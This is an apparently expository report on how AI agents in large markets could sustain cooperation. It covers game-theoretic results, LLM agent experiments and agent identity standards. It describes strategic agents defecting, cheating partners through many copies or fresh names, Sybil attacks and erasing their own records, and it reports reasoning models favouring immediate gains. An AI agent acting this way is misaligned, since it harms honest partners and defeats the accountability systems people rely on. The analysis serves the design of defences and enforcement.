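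In this prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns 1 unit more by defecting than by cooperating if its partner cooperates, and 3 units more if its partner defects. Dividing all payoffs by 5 to fit the scale from 0 to 1 makes *c* about 0.2. The table shows what the theorem implies for populations of different sizes, each with 1% defectors on average.

| Agents | Expected defectors | Δ | Most that strategic agents can cooperate |
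|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | no limit |
| 500 | 5 | 0.18 | about 90% of rounds |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 | about 20% of rounds |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | about 2% of rounds |

At these payoffs, the theorem therefore rules out very little cooperation among 500 agents, even though the contagion strategy would almost certainly fail among them. It rules out most cooperation among 10,000 strategic agents and nearly all among a million.

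The bound doesn't depend on the quality of the agents' information or on the chance of another round, so patience makes no difference. Players in repeated games usually cooperate more as they become more patient or observe one another better, but here an agent can't gain much by cooperating even if everyone can see every action.

In the shared database example, suppose that a public log records which account sent each query. An agent that exceeds the limit in every round looks just like a defector, and the others can retaliate only by sending more queries, which slows the database for everyone. They would have to do this in response to a single extra offender among about a hundred. If they could cut off the offender's access, the offender's payoff would depend on how the others treated it in particular, and the theorem would no longer apply.

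### Where the theorem does not apply

If every agent knew that the market contained exactly 100 defectors, the distribution would not be smooth. A count of 101 would prove that a strategic agent had switched to defecting, and Δ would be 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a similar example in which everyone knows that the number of defectors is even, and they call it rather artificial. A population probably could not get an exact count of its defectors without finding out who they are.

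AI agents may come closer to such cases than people do, because many of them are copies of the same model. Suppose the 10,000 agents consist of 100 copies each of 100 models, and that the copies of a model are either all defectors or all non-defectors. The number of defectors is then a multiple of 100, so a count of 101 would again reveal a switch. But if owners' instructions independently turn even 1% of the agents into defectors, the distribution of the number of defectors becomes smooth again and Δ falls back to about 0.04.

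The theorem also assumes a pairwise dominant action, and defection is not one in the assurance game. When nearly everyone cooperates in that game, defecting agents do worse than the rest, and strategic agents have no reason to join them. The theorem therefore does not rule out that Hobbes's moderates could keep the peace in a large anonymous population.

A related argument covers some games without a pairwise dominant action. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply it to a market in which many firms try to keep prices high by restricting output, and a few firms don't realise that the others are colluding. Total industry profits fall towards zero as the number of firms grows.

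Partners also have to meet more or less at random. With the payoffs used here, Sugaya and Wolitzky's condition requires that the pair of agents most likely to meet be at most about 1.4 times as likely to meet as the least likely pair. This excludes agents that deal mostly within small circles. The condition also excludes agents that can recognise their partners, since two agents that meet often can then punish each other directly. Sugaya and Wolitzky later found that direct punishment also fails if any given pair meets rarely.

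Information about a partner's past can help even when the two agents never meet again. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) studied an infinite population in which each agent sees a few of its partner's past actions towards others. They too found that a small share of agents with fixed behaviour destroys contagion. But cooperation can survive if agents see at least two past actions and gain more by defecting against a defecting partner than against a cooperative one. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, those gains are 3 and 1, so it meets the second condition.

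The rule that works is to cooperate if the sample of a partner's record contains no defections, defect if it contains two or more, and sometimes defect if it contains one. Unlike contagion, this rule mainly punishes agents that have defected. It requires a record that follows an agent from one partner to the next, and an agent can escape its record if it can change its name at will.

### Strategic and honest majorities

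Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem shows that incentives can't keep strategic agents cooperating in a large anonymous population. It applies when everyone except the defectors is strategic, but most agents in the market of 10,000 are honest. The theorem gives no reason to think that honest agents would defect.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's extension of the theorem to several kinds of fixed behaviour confirms this. It adds a term to the bound that grows with the share of agents whose behaviour is fixed, since some of them may always cooperate. If 99% of the agents always cooperate, that term alone is larger than the difference between universal cooperation and universal defection, so the bound does not rule out any level of cooperation.

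The theorem still matters for any strategic agents in a mostly honest market. Suppose that 90% of the 10,000 agents are honest, 9% are strategic and 1% are defectors. The strategic agents can cooperate in at most about 20% of rounds, so an honest agent is cheated in 8% to 10% of its dealings instead of 1%. In the earlier model of single dealings, an honest agent that loses 8 units to a hostile partner starts guarding when the chance of meeting one reaches 10%. A modest number of strategic agents could therefore lead honest agents to guard, even though the original defectors were too few to do so.

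*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) recommends telling the two kinds of majority apart with experiments in which self-interest and concern for the other side lead to different choices, for example by varying how much the model gains from cooperating.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this sort. The researchers tell a model either that future partners will see its choice or that the choice is anonymous and unrecorded, and compare how often it cooperates. An honest agent should cooperate equally often in both cases, if it believes what it is told.

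In these tests of small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), models tuned to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them, while reasoning models tended to pursue immediate gains. After a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff over all rounds, several of the reasoning models cooperated more with partners that reciprocated, as a strategic agent would. The reminder helps in a long series of dealings with one partner, but in a large anonymous population a strategic agent that considers its long-term payoff still does better by defecting.

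### Exploitation and replacement

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and 1% of agents defecting, an honest agent loses only 1% of its income to exploitation and averages 3.96 per round. A defector averages 4.98, about 26% more, so the honest agent's owner may replace it with one that cheats.

Owners gain more by replacing a cooperating agent with a defecting one as cooperators become rarer. If a share *h* of the population cooperates, a cooperating agent earns 4*h* and a defecting one earns 3 + 2*h*. The defector's advantage is 3 − 2*h*, which is about 1 when nearly everyone cooperates and 2 when half do. Owners who copy the highest earners would eventually bring everyone's earnings down to 3, even if no cooperating agent changed its own strategy.

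Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated owners who behave this way. In their motivating example, which is close to the shared database, many AI assistants use one service with limited capacity, can't identify one another, and have no way to agree on how much each may use. They asked three language models to write strategies for games of this type, with instructions to be either selfish or concerned for the group, and turned the strategies into programs. The programs received the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities.

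In one part of the study, 512 simulated users each chose a model and an attitude, compared their earnings with those of randomly chosen peers, and tended to copy peers who had earned more. When the games had 64 players, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low. Willis and colleagues intend this to show where imitation leads, not how quickly a real market would get there. Some real owners might also keep an honest agent that earned less for legal or moral reasons, but the simulated users had no such reasons.

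Selection can remove a good trait even if nobody intends it to. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran markets of 20 agents that earned money by answering arithmetic problems. The agents used the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a slightly altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents replaced it. The agents never learned how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt.

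One version of the market charged agents for the length of their output and paid them the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Over 25 rounds, the share of correct answers fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that worked through the problems wrote more and went bankrupt. Buyers who can't check what they receive would put careful sellers at a similar disadvantage, although arithmetic accuracy is not the same as honesty. Another version charged nothing for output and fined agents five times their fee for each wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%, with the same model and the same replacement process.

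## What changes when agents can be told apart by name

Suppose every agent in the market of 10,000 has a name that it cannot change, drop or lend to another agent. Its partners see the name before they deal with the agent and remember it afterwards, but they still don't see the agent's type.

An agent can know its partner's name, record or type without knowing the other two. A seller that registered this morning has a name but no record, and nobody knows its type. A payment service could certify to a buyer that its next partner delivered all of its last 40 orders, without revealing the partner's name. If a market admitted only copies of one model that its developer had shown to be honest, and hid their names and histories, each agent would know only its partner's type. A name and a good record don't reveal an agent's type, since a strategic agent may have both.

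### Names without communication

Names let agents punish a cheat without punishing everyone else, which is impossible in the anonymous populations covered by Sugaya and Wolitzky's (2020) theorem. In the simplest method, each victim stops cooperating with the agent that cheated it. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, this threat deters a strategic agent only if the agent expects to meet the same partner at least once more. When 10,000 agents meet at random, a repeat meeting takes about 10,000 further rounds on average.

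If the agents expect only 1,000 rounds, any two of them will meet 0.1 times on average. About 95% of an agent's dealings are then with partners it has never met, so remembering who cheated it helps an honest agent only in the other 5%.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, proved that no strategy that uses names solves this problem if the agents can't talk. In their model, each player independently has a small chance of being a defector and is otherwise strategic. Players meet in random pairs, recognise their partners, and see what their current partner does. If the population is much larger than the number of rounds the players expect to play, cooperation falls towards zero.

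In a large population, victims meet the agent that cheated them too rarely to punish it, so other agents have to, and they first need to know who cheated. Agents that can't talk can inform their partners only by cooperating or defecting, which conveys one bit per round. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that keeping meaningful track of *N* agents takes a number of bits, and therefore of rounds, proportional to *N*, so the threat of punishment is too distant to deter cheating. Wolitzky adds in his survey that showing every agent the latest actions of, say, ten randomly chosen others would not help, because the number of agents to track grows with the population but the amount of information does not.

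The theorem describes very large populations, and its proof indicates roughly how large. With 1% defectors, the payoffs used here and a 95% chance of another round, the proof's upper bound implies that strategic agents in a population of a million can cooperate in at most about 13% of rounds. For 10,000 agents, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit cooperation.

*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) had already shown that names don't sustain cooperation when the group is large relative to the players' patience, meaning that the expected number of rounds is far below √*N*. The 2021 paper raises this threshold to *N*. For a million agents, the earlier result applies if they expect far fewer than 1,000 rounds, and the later one if they expect far fewer than a million. In both cases, the obstacle is that a given pair rarely meets when the population is large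 relative to the number of rounds. The threshold can't be much higher than *N*, because agents that expect many more than *N* rounds meet each partner often enough to punish it themselves.

### What talk adds

The conclusion reverses if partners can exchange messages before they act, even though nothing forces them to tell the truth. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a simple rule in which each agent keeps a blacklist of those it believes have cheated a non-defector. When two agents meet, they exchange blacklists and add the new names to their own. Each then cooperates unless the other is on its list.

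In a population of 10,000, news of a cheat takes at least 14 rounds to reach everyone, and the paper proves that it very probably takes no more than a fixed multiple of that time. Defection spreads equally fast under the contagion strategy, but agents that talk also pass on the cheat's name, so the others can exclude the cheat and keep cooperating among themselves.

The messages have to be long enough to cover a substantial share of the population agent by agent. A blacklist needs only one bit per agent, or 1.25 kilobytes for 10,000 agents and 125 kilobytes for a million. Software can send that much almost instantly, although people could not recite it before every purchase.

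Shared information also protects honest agents much better than private memory does. Suppose all the agents can read and add to one public blacklist. Each of the 100 defectors can then cheat about once before everyone refuses to deal with it. Over 1,000 dealings, an honest agent would meet a defector about ten times without the blacklist. With the blacklist, it has about a 1% chance of meeting one that can still cheat it. Nearly all of this risk is in the first round, when no agent has a record. Agents with a lot to lose may want others to go first, but the blacklist stays empty if they all wait.

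Under the blacklist rule, an agent that hears of many defectors may conclude that few cooperative partners are left and stop cooperating too. Agents who foresee this have a reason to stop even earlier. Sugaya and Wolitzky avoid this problem with a more complicated strategy, in which agents cooperate only after establishing through talk that enough of the others are not defectors. They caution against taking this strategy literally as a description of how real groups behave.

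Another difficulty is that an agent that defects against a known cheat can look like a cheat itself. Listing agents only if they defected while their partner cooperated avoids most of these mistakes. Wolitzky points out that the problem largely disappears if agents can walk away from a deal instead of defecting in it. An agent gains nothing by walking away from a cooperative partner, so others don't need to find out whether it had a good reason to.

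False reports are harder to deal with. The defectors in the 2021 model are selfish but not malicious, and the paper leaves open what happens if some agents lie to harm others. Ordinary traders may not report truthfully either. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2021) found that if both sides of a deal can gain by cheating, traders have an incentive to report cheats truthfully only when the volume of trade is low. If only one side can gain, the need to keep reports truthful doesn't limit the volume of trade. A market for AI services could have buyers pay in advance, so that only sellers can cheat.

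Retaliation can also distort reports. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often answered a bad rating with a bad rating of their own, according to a study that Wolitzky summarises. In 2008 eBay began letting only buyers give ratings, probably for this reason.

### Population-dominant actions

A blacklist deters cheating only if a defector loses something when others refuse to deal with it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, worked out when it does. In their model, players have names and can treat one another differently. As in the anonymous theorem, each player may be a defector, and nobody can predict the exact number of defectors.

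The result depends on whether the defectors' action is *population dominant*, meaning that an agent taking it earns more than the population average whenever some agents act differently. Formally, for some positive constant *c*, the agent's payoff must exceed the average by at least *c* times the share of the population taking other actions.

The theorem for anonymous agents used the stricter idea of a pairwise dominant action, where any agent taking the action earns more than every agent that doesn't. Such an action is usually impossible when agents have names, because the others can single out one cooperative agent and reward it until it earns more than the defectors. A defector may still earn more than the average agent.

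If the defectors' action is population dominant, strategic agents in a large population will almost always take it too. The reasoning is the same as for the anonymous theorem, except that it compares the defectors' earnings with the strategic agents' average instead of with each agent's earnings. The share of rounds in which strategic agents cooperate is at most

Δ(1 + *c*)/*c*,

where Δ is the detectability defined earlier and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Again, neither patience nor better observation loosens the bound.

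Copies of one model could be an exception. The proof assumes that the link between two agents' types is equally close for every pair. If two copies always had the same type, and one defected while the other kept cooperating, observers would know that the first was only imitating a defector. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the theorem typically fails when some agents are linked in this way. Differing instructions from owners would weaken this exception.

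### Trade, public goods and side effects

The table shows average earnings per round when 99% of the agents cooperate and 1% defect. The trade rows use the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier. In the public good rows, each agent starts with one unit, and the pool triples whatever the agents contribute.

| | Cooperating agent | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Trade without names | 3.96 | 4.98 |
| Trade with names and a complete blacklist | 3.99 | 3.00 |
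| Public good | 2.97 | 3.97 |
| Public good with bonuses for contributors | 2.96 | 3.97 |
| Public good with a fine of 1.5 for non-contributors | 2.97 | 2.47 |

In pairwise trade, defecting against everyone is no longer population dominant once agents have names, because the others can cooperate with one another and defect against the defector, which then earns less than the average. Blacklisting defectors in this way also removes the incentive for owners to replace honest agents with defecting ones. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if the agents are patient enough and see every action, there is an equilibrium in which all the strategic agents cooperate with one another.

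A public good is different because everyone benefits from it, including those that contribute nothing. In the paper's version, players can also send one another money, and one cent of every dollar sent is lost. This lets the group reward each contributor by name, but defectors won't pay for the rewards, so the money can only come from other contributors. If each contributor receives a bonus of 1 unit, the contributors together pay slightly more than they receive. Contributing nothing and paying nobody therefore remains population dominant.

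A single outside funder can solve this by paying each agent that contributes, if it has enough money and everyone knows that it will keep its word. Strategic agents will then contribute. A large group of funders fails if each has a small chance of never paying, because in equilibrium almost none of them pays.

An involuntary fine works without an outside funder. It takes away something the defector already has, so in the example any fine above 1 unit leaves defectors with less than contributors. The fine doesn't make the 100 defectors contribute, but it stops strategic agents from joining them. Exclusion can't do this, because it only withholds what others would have given the defector in their own dealings with it, and the defector keeps its unit and its share of the public good.

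The paper's remaining case lies between trade and a public good. An agent gives up *C* to help its partner, the partner gains *B*, and every other agent gains *X* as a side effect. For example, an agent might give up 1 to repair a fault in its partner's software, and the partner might gain 5. *X* is zero if the repair works only on the partner's system, and positive if the partner publishes it for other agents to use.

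Suppose one agent defects, and all the others help one another but refuse to help the defector. An agent in a cooperating pair gains *B* − *C* from the pair's two acts of help. The defector gains *X* from each of those acts, or 2*X* in total. The defector and the cooperating agent benefit equally from everyone else's repairs, so exclusion leaves the defector worse off only if 2*X* is less than *B* − *C*. In the software example, the defector ends up 2 units behind if *X* is 1 and 2 units ahead if *X* is 3.

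Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in large populations, strategic agents almost always defect if *X* is greater than (*B* − *C*)/2. If *X* is smaller, they can always cooperate with one another, given enough patience and perfect observation. The threshold does not depend on population size.

### Services and shared resources

Permanent names and a reliable blacklist could replace a central authority among agents that trade services. Such a blacklist is itself a shared enforcement mechanism, so Hobbes's fifth premise could be true of this market even though his argument for a sovereign fails.

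Names and shared information don't protect the common database in the same way. An offender that nobody will trade with can still query it, and benefits from the other agents' restraint as much as they do.

The operator could change this by requiring a key for every query and cancelling the keys of offenders. It could also require a deposit for each key and keep the money after a violation, which would be an involuntary fine. Both measures require a person or program that can deny access. Other shared resources, such as the open web, have nobody who can control access to the whole resource. If agents fill the web with junk pages, search results get worse for everyone, and no single operator can shut the offenders out.

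The agents could also refuse to trade with anyone that overuses the database. Whether this deters a strategic agent depends on how much trade is worth to it. With the figures in the table, and treating restraint as a contribution to the public good, a blacklisted agent loses 0.99 units per round in trade but gains 1 unit by overusing the database, so it still gains slightly overall. If trade were worth twice as much, the threat would work, except against agents that use the database but never trade.

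### Who imposes the fine

The 2023 theorem shows what a fine can achieve but not who would impose it. Agents could in principle fine one another without a central authority. But fining an offender usually requires some sacrifice from the agent that does it, while the whole population shares the benefit, so each agent would prefer to leave the job to others.

A specialised enforcer also needs a reason to act. Wolitzky describes a model he built with Daron Acemoglu in which an enforcer must give something up to punish an offender. The enforcer gains nothing by punishing if all cooperation ends after an offence, but it has a reason to punish if the other agents will resume cooperating only after it has done so. So even a powerful enforcer may depend on the cooperation of the population it polices.

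### When agents cannot see who was at fault

The 2023 paper's positive results assume that every agent sees every action without error. In practice, a deal can fail even though both sides acted in good faith. A data set may be useless because the seller was careless or because the buyer's instructions were vague, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) modelled this problem in a very large population. A deal succeeds with probability *p* if both partners cooperate and always fails if either defects. Partners can see each other's complete record of successes and failures, but not who was responsible for a failure. The model excludes arrangements in which two partners defect even though both would do better by cooperating.

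Let *g* be the extra gain from cheating a cooperative partner, divided by what each partner gains when both cooperate instead of defecting. Cooperation is impossible if *p* is below

4*g*/(1 + *g*)².

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, *g* is 1, so *p* would have to be 1, which means any chance of an innocent failure rules out cooperation. If *g* is 0.25, cooperation can survive a failure rate of up to 36%. With a failure rate of 10% and a long enough horizon, the agents can keep about 92% of the gains from cooperating.

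Failures do this much damage because agents have to punish some failures to deter cheating, and some of those they punish are innocent. The innocent agents then stop cooperating, so their later deals also fail and damage their new partners' records. Fudenberg and Wolitzky find that cooperation therefore declines faster as noise increases in a large community than between two permanent partners. They conclude that communities are comparatively good at supporting low-stakes dealings, where agents gain less by cheating. For larger deals between strangers, agents would need some way to tell which side caused a failure.

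## Keeping names and records attached to AI agents

Names protect trade in services only if an agent that others refuse to deal with can't come back under a new name. The owner of an AI agent can copy it, swap the model it runs on, or give its password to another program, and each of these weakens the link between a name's record and the agent that earned it.

### What a name refers to

A name can refer to an agent's owner, to its operator (the company that runs the software, often for many owners), to the model, to one running copy, or to whoever holds a secret cryptographic key. The table shows what happens to each kind of name when an owner starts a thousand copies of an agent, when a developer updates the model overnight, and when an agent lends its key to another.

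| Name refers to | A thousand copies | An overnight update | A lent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | All share one record | Record continues, but behaviour may change | Owner answers for the borrower |
| Operator | All share a record with other customers' agents | Record continues, but behaviour may change | Operator answers for the borrower |
| Model | All share a record with every other user's copies | New name, empty record | Name may describe the wrong model |
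| Running copy | A thousand names, all with empty records | New name, empty record | Name points to the wrong copy |
| Key holder | One record if they share the key | Record continues, but behaviour may change | Partners can't tell borrower from lender |

Exclusion works best when it hurts whoever decides how the agent behaves. A running copy may last only a few minutes, so barring it from the market has almost no effect on its owner. Barring a model hurts many owners who did nothing wrong. The owner is the most sensible target, but if records name only the owner, the owner can benefit from the same good reputation through many agents at once.

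Suppose an owner has run one honest agent for a year and expects it to make another 100 deals. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, the agent's reputation lets it earn 4 units instead of 3 in each deal, so the reputation is worth 100 units. The owner now starts 1,000 copies under the same name, and each cheats one partner in the same minute. Each copy earns 5 units, which is 2 more than it would get from a partner that refused to cooperate. The owner gains 2,000 units and loses the 100 that the reputation was worth. To prevent this, the market would have to limit how many deals one name can have open at a time.

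### The price of a new name

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet at random and can change their names at any time for free. Others can't tell a cheat with a new name from a real newcomer, so they can treat it no worse than they treat newcomers. If they welcome newcomers, cheats can avoid any penalty by changing their names.

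Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning they accept poor treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers suffer because nobody can distinguish them from cheats returning under new names, which brings back part of Hobbes's problem.

A newcomer might have to cooperate in its first deal while its partner defects. With the payoffs used here, it gets 0 instead of 4, which is enough to deter an agent that would gain 1 by cheating once and starting again as a newcomer. But the two agents earn 5 between them instead of 8, so the population loses 3 units for every newcomer. That is a small loss if agents stay for 100 deals. If owners start a fresh agent for every task and each makes only two deals, half of all agents are newcomers at any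 time, and none stays long enough to make up what it lost in its first deal.

Charging for names avoids this waste, because somebody receives the money. The price of a new name also caps the punishment for cheating. An agent with 100 deals ahead of it would lose 100 units if everyone permanently refused to cooperate with it, but it can escape that loss by buying a new name. The table assumes that the agent gains 1 unit from each partner it cheats before the blacklist takes effect, and that others treat newcomers well.

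| Price of a new name | Most that a lifetime ban can cost | Partners it must cheat per name to profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 |

With a public blacklist, an agent that handles one deal at a time can cheat about one partner per name, so even a price of 5 deters it. The owner with 1,000 copies would profit from cheating at every price in the table.

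High prices for names also keep out honest agents that trade rarely. An agent that expects five deals gains 5 units from cooperation, so it won't pay 50 for a name. Friedman and Resnick recognised this drawback of entry fees. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest agents, but someone would have to hold the money and decide who forfeits it.

They also described free names that can't be replaced. An intermediary checks that an applicant hasn't applied before, then signs a name without seeing it. The owner can trade under that name without revealing who they are, but can't get another. The method depends on the intermediary recognising people who apply twice.

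### One party with many names

A cheater can take a second name before the first is banned, and can pose as many parties at once. The computer scientist John Douceur named this the *Sybil attack* in a 2002 paper about networks without a central operator.

If a shared database allows 1,000 queries per name, someone who holds 1,000 names can send a million queries. An owner can also build good records for fifty names by trading among them, without serving any real customers. The owner can then cheat under one name and switch to another, which already has a good record and so isn't treated as a newcomer.

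Douceur showed that without a logically centralised authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. If a network asked every claimant to solve a puzzle that used an ordinary computer's full capacity, a party with 1,000 times that capacity could pass as 1,000 claimants. Unless everyone took the test at the same moment, one ordinary computer could also pass it repeatedly under different names. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones also fails once an attacker controls enough members to vouch for its other false identities.

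Tests of this kind still make each name harder to obtain, which may deter small frauds if the tests are hard enough. They don't establish that two names belong to different owners, which a blacklist requires.

### Records that agents can alter

Even a permanent name is of little use if its holder can edit the record attached to it. Online sellers, for example, may persuade customers to remove bad reviews or write good ones. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) models a very large population of strategic players who meet in random pairs and see each other's records. Between meetings, players can erase entries from their own records or, in another version of the model, add false ones.

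A player that can erase entries from its own record almost never cooperates if it stays in the population long enough. After any deal, it can delete the new entry and keep the record it had before, so its prospects never get worse and the threat of a bad reputation doesn't work. It cooperates only if that improves its prospects by some minimum amount. Its prospects can't keep rising by that amount forever, so it cooperates only a limited number of times.

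Suppose that agents stay for 1,000 rounds on average and value a unit in the next round at 95% of a unit now. With the payoffs used here, Pei's bound then allows cooperation in less than 4% of rounds. More patient agents may cooperate more, but never in more than a share

1 − *e*^(−*R*/*c*)

of rounds. *R* is the difference between the highest payoff and the payoff that a player can always secure for itself, and *c* is the smallest gain from defecting. Here *R* is 2 and *c* is 1, so the ceiling is about 86%, however patient the agents are and however long they stay.

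Pei has a stronger result for games like this one, in which defecting gains a player at least as much against a defector (3 here) as against a cooperator (1 here). If players can erase entries, nobody ever cooperates in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs. A player with the best possible prospects has nothing left to gain and is sure to defect. Others then have more reason to defect against that player than against anyone else, so a good record is no longer worth having. When nobody can alter records, the same feature of the payoffs helps cooperation, as in Heller and Mohlin's model.

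Letting players add false praise to their records does less damage than letting them erase complaints. If players can only add entries and the record otherwise contains no mistakes, full cooperation is possible. Each player cooperates as long as neither their own record nor their partner's contains a defection, and everyone ignores praise. If the record can contain mistakes, honest players sometimes get bad entries too. A player's prospects can then only decline, and long-lived players again almost never cooperate.

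A platform could reset records at random, which would have the same effect as shortening players' lives. This might prevent the near-total collapse among long-lived players, but the 86% ceiling would remain. A model update that gives an agent an empty record would have much the same effect.

These limits apply to strategic agents, since honest agents don't need a reputation to make them cooperate. But honest agents need accurate records to avoid cheats, so someone other than the agent itself has to keep the records of an agent's bad behavior.

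### Identity systems in late 2026

Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open specification, still in draft, that builds on the web's domain names. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives the example of an agent named payments.example.com, version 1.0.0. Identifying such an agent takes five steps:

1. The owner obtains a domain, in this case example.com.
2. The owner registers the agent with a registration authority, which ties the agent's name to the domain.
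3. A certificate links the name to a secret key that the agent holds.
4. The registration goes into a public transparency log, and a receipt lets others verify the entry.
5. Before dealing with the agent, a partner checks that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that the agent holds the key.

These checks prove that the other party holds the key registered for that name, but not that it is the agent that earned the name's reputation, since the owner may have lent the key or changed the model. The log records registrations but not whether the agent delivered what it sold. Agent Name Service leaves each application to decide what an identified agent may do.

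A .com domain costs roughly ten dollars a year, and its owner can create any number of names under it for free, so a blacklist has to include example.com and not just payments.example.com. A banned owner can still return by buying another domain for about ten dollars, a price that may deter fraud over a cheap data set but not theft from a customer's accounts. The agent's name also contains a version number, so the market needs a rule for whether version 1.0.1 inherits the record of version 1.0.0.

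Companies can identify their own software by naming each running copy. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes how this works under a standard called SPIFFE. A program gives a checking service evidence of its code and the platform it runs on, and the service issues it a short-lived identity document. The document gives more information than a domain name about what is running, but it doesn't establish that the program will behave honestly. Outsiders also have to trust the company's checking service.

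Many agents have no identity of their own. They use API keys, which are long passwords that a program sends with each request. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that these keys don't prove identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it. Microsoft reports that it already sees abuse of shared keys among agents. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. It also recommends methods that make a stolen credential useless without a separate secret key. These methods don't stop an owner from lending someone both the credential and the key.

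NIST continued this work in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Its project began in February with a concept paper that drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project concentrates on agents that an organisation runs itself. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that it doesn't aim to manage external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. Almost all dealings in the market of 10,000 agents are with external agents of this kind. NIST also describes consumers' agents as the harder case, because a business has little control over their identity and may not be able to tell them from people.

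The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, discussed agent identity at its 127th meeting. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants discussed how existing standards blur the difference between a program and one running instance of it. When an agent creates a subagent for part of a task, it is similarly unclear what the subagent's partners need to know. Flanagan adds that knowing which software sent a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. An agent can also prove that it has authority to act without revealing who gave it that authority.

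*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and co-authors, 2024) proposes a broader scheme, in which each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, has an ID linked to information including safety certifications and whom to contact if the system malfunctions. A victim could then find out whom to pursue. The ID would be only as reliable as the party that supplied the information, and it wouldn't by itself stop an owner from starting another instance.

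### Who issues and revokes names

Revoking a name can be a severe sanction. Under ANS, partners check whether an agent's registration is current, so an agent that loses its registration loses every partner that insists on this check, even those that haven't heard what it did. Revocation takes effect for all these partners at once, whereas a blacklist leaves each reader to decide whether to deal with the agent.

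How quickly exclusion takes effect depends on the agent's credential. If an identity document lasts an hour and partners check only its expiry date, the issuer can exclude an agent by refusing to renew the document. An agent that makes one deal a minute could still cheat up to 60 partners before it expires. An API key with no expiry date keeps working until someone cancels it.

An issuer that allows each owner only one name is already a shared enforcement mechanism, because it makes that rule hard for anyone to break. If it revokes names only when a key leaks or a registration turns out to be false, it enforces no other rule. If it also revokes the names of agents that cheat their customers, it is judging and punishing conduct, which makes it a central authority in a market that accepts only its names.

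The web has many companies that sell domains and many that issue certificates, so an owner who has a dispute with one can go to another. AI agents could also have competing issuers, but if ten issuers each allow an owner one name and don't compare their lists, the owner can have ten names and move to the next issuer after each ban. To close this gap, the issuers would have to combine their lists, and the combined list would become a shared enforcement mechanism.

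Permanent names therefore can't replace shared enforcement, because they rely on it. But the enforcer's job can be narrow. Under Friedman and Resnick's scheme for irreplaceable names, the intermediary only prevents owners from obtaining new names, and traders decide which names to avoid. The intermediary can't tell which name belongs to which owner, so it can't single out an owner's name for revocation. This also partly addresses Flanagan's concern that agent identifiers could let different services piece together what a person is doing.

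### What other agents should see

Agents in a market could cooperate less well if they see all the information attached to one another, even if it is reliable. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of language models. In one game, the agents had 20 rounds to elect a leader with at least 75% of the vote. In another, they voted to remove members until the group was small enough. The whole group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by favouring its own family.

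When the agents could see each other's family labels, they split into factions along family lines. This happened in all 24 experiments with labels, whether the labels were true or false, and in none of the 12 without them. True labels reduced the average success rate from 96% to 81%, and groups used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the units of text that models process). In the removal game with 12 agents, the success rate fell by 39%.

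The labels themselves caused the split. When the researchers shuffled the family names so that agents saw false ones, the agents mostly split along the false names. Colour labels that revealed nothing about the models had a similar effect. These experiments tested coordination among small groups of open models that had no reason to cheat, so they don't show how labels would affect fraud.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents while a coordinating system keeps a record of them for accountability. A company can do this for its own agents, but a market of strangers would need a party that everyone trusts to hold the names.

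Publishing past conduct doesn't reliably help either. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran public goods games in which a leader could fine members and members could offer the leader bribes. Showing everyone past contributions, bribe offers and fines had mixed effects on how much the agents contributed.

In both experiments, the harm came from labels that several agents shared, so neither is a case against individual names. In the groups without family labels, agents still knew which member had sent each message, and no factions formed. A name that identifies only the owner is also a shared label, since all of the owner's agents carry it. Agents might therefore favour partners from their own domain, although the experiments didn't test this.

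## Auditing agents for defection

Names and reliable records help honest agents avoid cheats only if somebody notices the cheating and reports it. A buyer in the market of 10,000 agents may not discover for months that a contract check was worthless. When the shared database slows down, no single agent suffers enough to investigate who caused it. Rival sellers may also report cheating that never happened.

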